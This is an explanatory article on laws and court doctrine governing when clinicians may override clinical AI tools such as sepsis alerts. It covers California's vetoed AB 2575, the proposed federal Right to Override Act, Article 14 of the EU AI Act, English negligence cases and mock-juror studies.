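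According to Holland & Knight, Newsom objected that the "solely" standard was impractical and that the state's Labor Commissioner, who would have enforced it, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. Suppose a nurse dismisses an alert without visiting the patient, and the hospital suspends her. She says it is punishing the override, and the hospital says it is punishing the failure to visit. The bill allowed the commissioner to consider the hospital's evidence without making a final decision on whether she had met the standard of care, but the commissioner would still have had to judge whether the hospital's reason was genuine. That would not always require medical expertise. For example, the hospital's explanation would look doubtful if it had never suspended nurses who followed an alert without visiting the patient.

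Legislators may take up the issue again despite the veto. Newsom praised the bill's goals and urged them to return to those goals. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills on the unions' list, and that Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said there was still work to do on AI in healthcare.

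### What clinicians can learn about the inputs

A nurse who is protected from discipline may still not know whether the model has already used the information behind her objection. Earlier versions of AB 2575 would have helped her find out. The April version would have required hospitals to give everyone who used a tool a list of its inputs, a description of how it produced its outputs, and its known risks and limitations. Staff would have received this when hired and at least 90 days before a new tool came into use.

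Comsti told Capitol Weekly that nurses often don't know the inputs and so can't double-check the result. The hospital coalition replied that the required categories assumed a modern AI model and made no sense for older software. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the bill, preferred too much information to too little when lives were at stake, though it was open to a shorter list. Legislators removed the disclosure duties before they passed the bill. Even if Newsom had signed it, the bill would not have required anyone to tell Melissa Beebe whether the sepsis model had accounted for her patient's leukaemia.

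From January 2025, a federal rule from ONC required developers of certified record systems to give users 31 kinds of information about the predictive models they supplied, including the inputs, the intended use and the known risks. In December 2025, the agency proposed removing these requirements. Even with these requirements in place, a general list of inputs can show that a model uses cancer diagnoses, but not whether the model received a particular patient's diagnosis.

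The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. In revised guidance issued in January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to some programs that give a single recommendation, but kept this condition. A doctor can check a nine-item score by hand but not a model made of hundreds of small decision trees, so developers of complex models have a reason to seek FDA review, as Johns Hopkins did for its sepsis system. The agency's approval is evidence that a device works for its intended use, but it doesn't settle what a nurse should do when a patient looks much worse than the score indicates.

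### A federal right to override

A bill in Congress would give clinicians across the country much of what AB 2575 offered in California. Senator Edward Markey introduced it on 9 October 2025, and Congress.wiki lists no progress since then. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

The *Right to Override Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" a system's output. A hospital would have to let a professional override promptly if, in her judgement at the time, it was appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. This standard is fairer than judging her by the outcome, but she could sincerely judge an override appropriate because of a decisive fact the model doesn't account for, a hunch or a bad memory of last week's patient.

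Hospitals would also have to train staff in how to override a system, what data went into it, where it might be biased, and "the circumstances where an AI/CDSS override is appropriate". (CDSS stands for clinical decision support system.) The bill doesn't define those circumstances, so each hospital would have to work them out, with advice from a committee that met at least quarterly, had at least as many non-managers as managers, and included any union that represented the staff.

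The employment protections would bar employers from responding to a proper override with dismissal, a worse schedule, a poor review, the loss of admitting privileges or the refusal of a promotion, among other penalties. The Department of Labor could fine a violator up to $76,987, or $769,870 for repeat violations, and clinicians could sue for up to three times their losses. The ban covers only overrides, so unlike AB 2575, it would not protect a nurse whose employer punished her for following a system that turned out to be wrong, which is the other half of Ortega's double bind.

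The bill's most awkward provision would bar a hospital from sharing "override data" about a particular professional, or about a group so small that its members could be inferred. The term covers any data on how far people follow or depart from a system's outputs, including the software's audit trail. The provision would make it harder for managers to rank nurses by how often they follow the system. It is reasonable to fear such rankings, because an override rate is a poor measure of the quality of decisions.

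The bill could also obstruct the individual track records that Meehl proposed. It doesn't forbid hospitals from collecting such data, and it expressly allows reviews of how well the AI performs, but it doesn't define sharing. A quality team might be within the law if it showed a nurse her own results, but would probably break the law if it told her supervisor that she had been right in 18 of 20 overrides. Without that figure, the supervisor would have no evidence for giving her more freedom than a colleague who had been right in eight.

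Most clinicians would lose little, since they make too few overrides for an individual record to mean much, and a hospital could still publish results for a large ward. Clinicians who are very good or very bad at overriding would lose more. A better provision would let an independent reviewer keep individual records and show them to the clinician, and would forbid managers from using raw override rates to decide pay or discipline.

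The bill also makes exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their care and for legal actions, including malpractice suits. According to Congress.wiki, the second exception exposes clinicians to legal risk. A lawyer suing a nurse could therefore obtain data that the nurse's colleagues could not use to learn from her successes.

### Human oversight in Europe

The European Union puts more of the burden on software developers. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, they must build high-risk systems that a person can oversee effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who needed permission to skip a blood draw might be competent to oversee a sepsis alert but lack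 the authority.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as it does for most diagnostic AI. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other European safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

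Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily, which the American texts mostly don't mention. But knowing about this bias does not prevent it, and the ability to reverse an output doesn't help clinicians decide when to do so.

The table sets out what each law or bill demands of an override, together with the English negligence test.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Test for an override | Protection for someone who followed a wrong output |
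|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | In force from January 2027 | The professional can use independent judgement | None specified |
| AB 2575 | Vetoed | The worker meets the standard of care and stays within scope | From retaliation by the employer |
| Right to Override Act | No progress since October 2025 | The professional judges it appropriate for the patient | None specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to August 2028 for medical devices | The overseer decides to disregard the output | None specified |
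| English negligence law | In force | A responsible body of peers would support it on logical grounds | Often, if an official body has endorsed the tool |

None of these tests depends on how often similar overrides have been right. The first four mainly determine who may decide, while AB 2575 and negligence law use professional standards to assess the quality of the decision. Those standards can take past results into account, but only if somebody has recorded them.

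### When a patient sues

Negligence law deals with individual decisions after harm has occurred. In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. The test comes from *Bolam* (1957), in which a man was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because nobody had given him a muscle relaxant or held him down. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether either was necessary, and he lost. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must be logical and defensible. Mulheron (2026), in *Ten years on*, stresses that this addition is narrow. A judge may not reject the doctor's experts just because the patient's are more persuasive.

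Suppose a well-tested model gives a man a 30% risk of sepsis, but his doctor withholds antibiotics because the man is joking over lunch, and he dies of sepsis. His family would have to show either that no responsible body of doctors would have been reassured by his behaviour, or that there was no logical basis for being reassured. They would also have to show that antibiotics would probably have saved him. If prompt treatment saves 40 of every 100 such patients, the family would normally lose even if the override was careless, because he would probably have died anyway.

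A more accurate model does not by itself change the test for negligence. Berz argues that an English doctor should have to justify departing from a model's output only when three conditions hold: using the model is lawful and suits the patient, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it produced that output. Even then, an override would not automatically be negligent, but the doctor would have to justify it by pointing to something about the patient or a recognised limitation of the model.

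Berz's argument against a general duty to follow the better predictor is less convincing. She says a patient would have to show that the model's superiority was decisive "in the context of this case, with this patient, and this doctor". A model that beats the average doctor may not beat an outstanding one, but Berz also explains that negligence law holds every doctor to a common standard so that courts need not measure each one's ability. And average accuracy is often the best evidence anyone has about a single case, as Grove and Meehl showed with their two revolvers. Berz's stronger argument is that the law requires only a reasonable decision, which need not be the most accurate one available.

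A nurse who thinks a patient looks ill but can't say why would struggle to meet Berz's conditions. Berz writes that "mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction" would not excuse a clinician who declined to use an endorsed tool at all, and it probably wouldn't excuse an unexplained override either. A bad feeling is a weak defence in court, but a track record could help by giving experts evidence to examine, such as that 16% of the patients who gave the nurse this feeling had sepsis, when treatment starts at a 10% risk.

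### Following a model that is wrong

A clinician can also face a claim for following a model. Berz imagines a doctor who orders no further tests because a program has failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the program and the doctor used it as intended, following it would normally be reasonable. The decision would be harder to defend if the patient was outside the group the program was designed for, if the program's instructions called for a second test, or if other evidence pointed to a tumour.

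Berz adds that it could be negligent to rely on a program that nobody has validated for the patient's group. But as Bishop and Trout argued about untested formulas, the program should be judged against the alternatives. A careful doctor might have ordered a scan, which would have been better than trusting either the program or her own guess.

Someone who ignores a visible sign is in a weaker legal position. Berz concludes that blindly relying on an output that contradicts clinical indicators may itself fall below the standard of care. If Hart had seen the dialysis catheter and started the fluids without telling anyone, the alert would have been a poor excuse for failing to speak up. He would not necessarily have been liable for any harm, though, because many doctors give dialysis patients the full volume and could have testified that this was reasonable.

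American judges have sometimes expressed the duty to take precautions as a formula, which Berz discusses. A precaution is worthwhile when

B < P × L,

where B is its burden, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Take the woman whose model gives her a 4% risk of sepsis after bowel surgery. Suppose that repeating her observations costs one unit of effort, that doing so would prevent serious harm in a quarter of the patients who have sepsis, and that the harm amounts to 500 units. Then P is 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.01, and P × L is five units, well above the cost of the check. A nurse could accept the model's estimate, be right to withhold antibiotics, and still be careless if she didn't look again. English courts weigh the same considerations without treating them as a calculation, and in practice nobody knows the figures this precisely.

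Patients can also sue because nobody told them about a risk or an alternative. Mulheron explains that a doctor must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. The doctor need only mention treatments that are clinically reasonable, and professional opinion determines which ones are. In *McCulloch* (2023), a cardiologist did not suggest anti-inflammatory drugs to a 39-year-old man, who later died of inflammation around the heart. His family's claim failed because responsible doctors supported the view that the drugs were not a reasonable option for a man with no pain and no clear diagnosis.

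A doctor who overrides a recommendation for antibiotics should therefore ask whether her peers would consider the drugs reasonable. If a well-tested model recommends them, many probably would, and she should tell the patient that they are an option. Berz thinks a doctor may also have to tell the patient if the model is known to be less reliable for similar patients, but not if it simply hasn't been tested on them.

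### What mock jurors think

Judges usually decide negligence cases in England, but in the United States juries often do. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. A program had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the program recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose gave the doctor no similar protection.

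In a later experiment, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, mock jurors considered cases against radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. With no AI involved, 56% of jurors sided with the patient in the bleed case. That rose to 73% when an AI program had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. For the cancer, the figure rose from 65% to 79%. Radiologists gained little protection when the program had also missed the abnormality. Telling jurors how often the program raised false alarms lowered the figure for the bleed to 49% but made much less difference for the cancer.

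These participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a real jury would. The radiologists also had no information that the program lacked, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a nurse who had seen a catheter. The results do suggest that a clinician who overrides a correct warning will look worse to jurors than one who missed the same problem without a program's help.

That could discourage good overrides, because those that turn out well rarely reach court. When only one in seven flagged patients has sepsis, a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right six times out of seven, and none of those six patients would have a reason to sue. A hospital that wants juries to understand this should record how often its alerts are false.

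### Who pays when nobody overrides

If a clinician misses a model's error, the patient may sue the developer and the hospital as well as the clinician. Either could argue that the clinician's failure to override was a superseding cause, a later event so important that it relieves those who acted earlier of liability. AB 2575 would have abolished that defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system.

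Suppose a technical fault feeds zeros into a sepsis model, as happened to the child-protection score in Allegheny County, and a nurse accepts the low estimate although the patient is plainly confused. A jury might hold the developer 70% responsible and the nurse 30%. If the developer proved that the nurse's mistake was a superseding cause, it would owe nothing. Under the bill, the developer could not have used her mistake to escape liability altogether, but it could still have pointed to her share of the fault or shown that it had taken reasonable precautions, such as warning hospitals about the model's limits.

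This was probably the best part of the bill. Automation bias is predictable, so a developer who relies on people to catch a model's errors should expect them to miss some. The provision also left room to blame a clinician who had ignored something obvious. After the veto, California still has a law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but the law doesn't rule out blaming the person who failed to override the system.

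Much depends on the evidence that survives. Berz describes an English case, *Keefe*, in which an employer had failed to take required noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. She argues that judges could take a similar approach when a hospital uses an opaque model and keeps no record of its output or of how the clinician weighed it. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, by contrast, a missing call log did not count against the defendant because there had been no duty to keep it.

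The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since patients in England generally have three years to bring a claim. A clinician who overrides a model should make her own note of the reasons, because the log may have been deleted by the time anyone asks about the decision.
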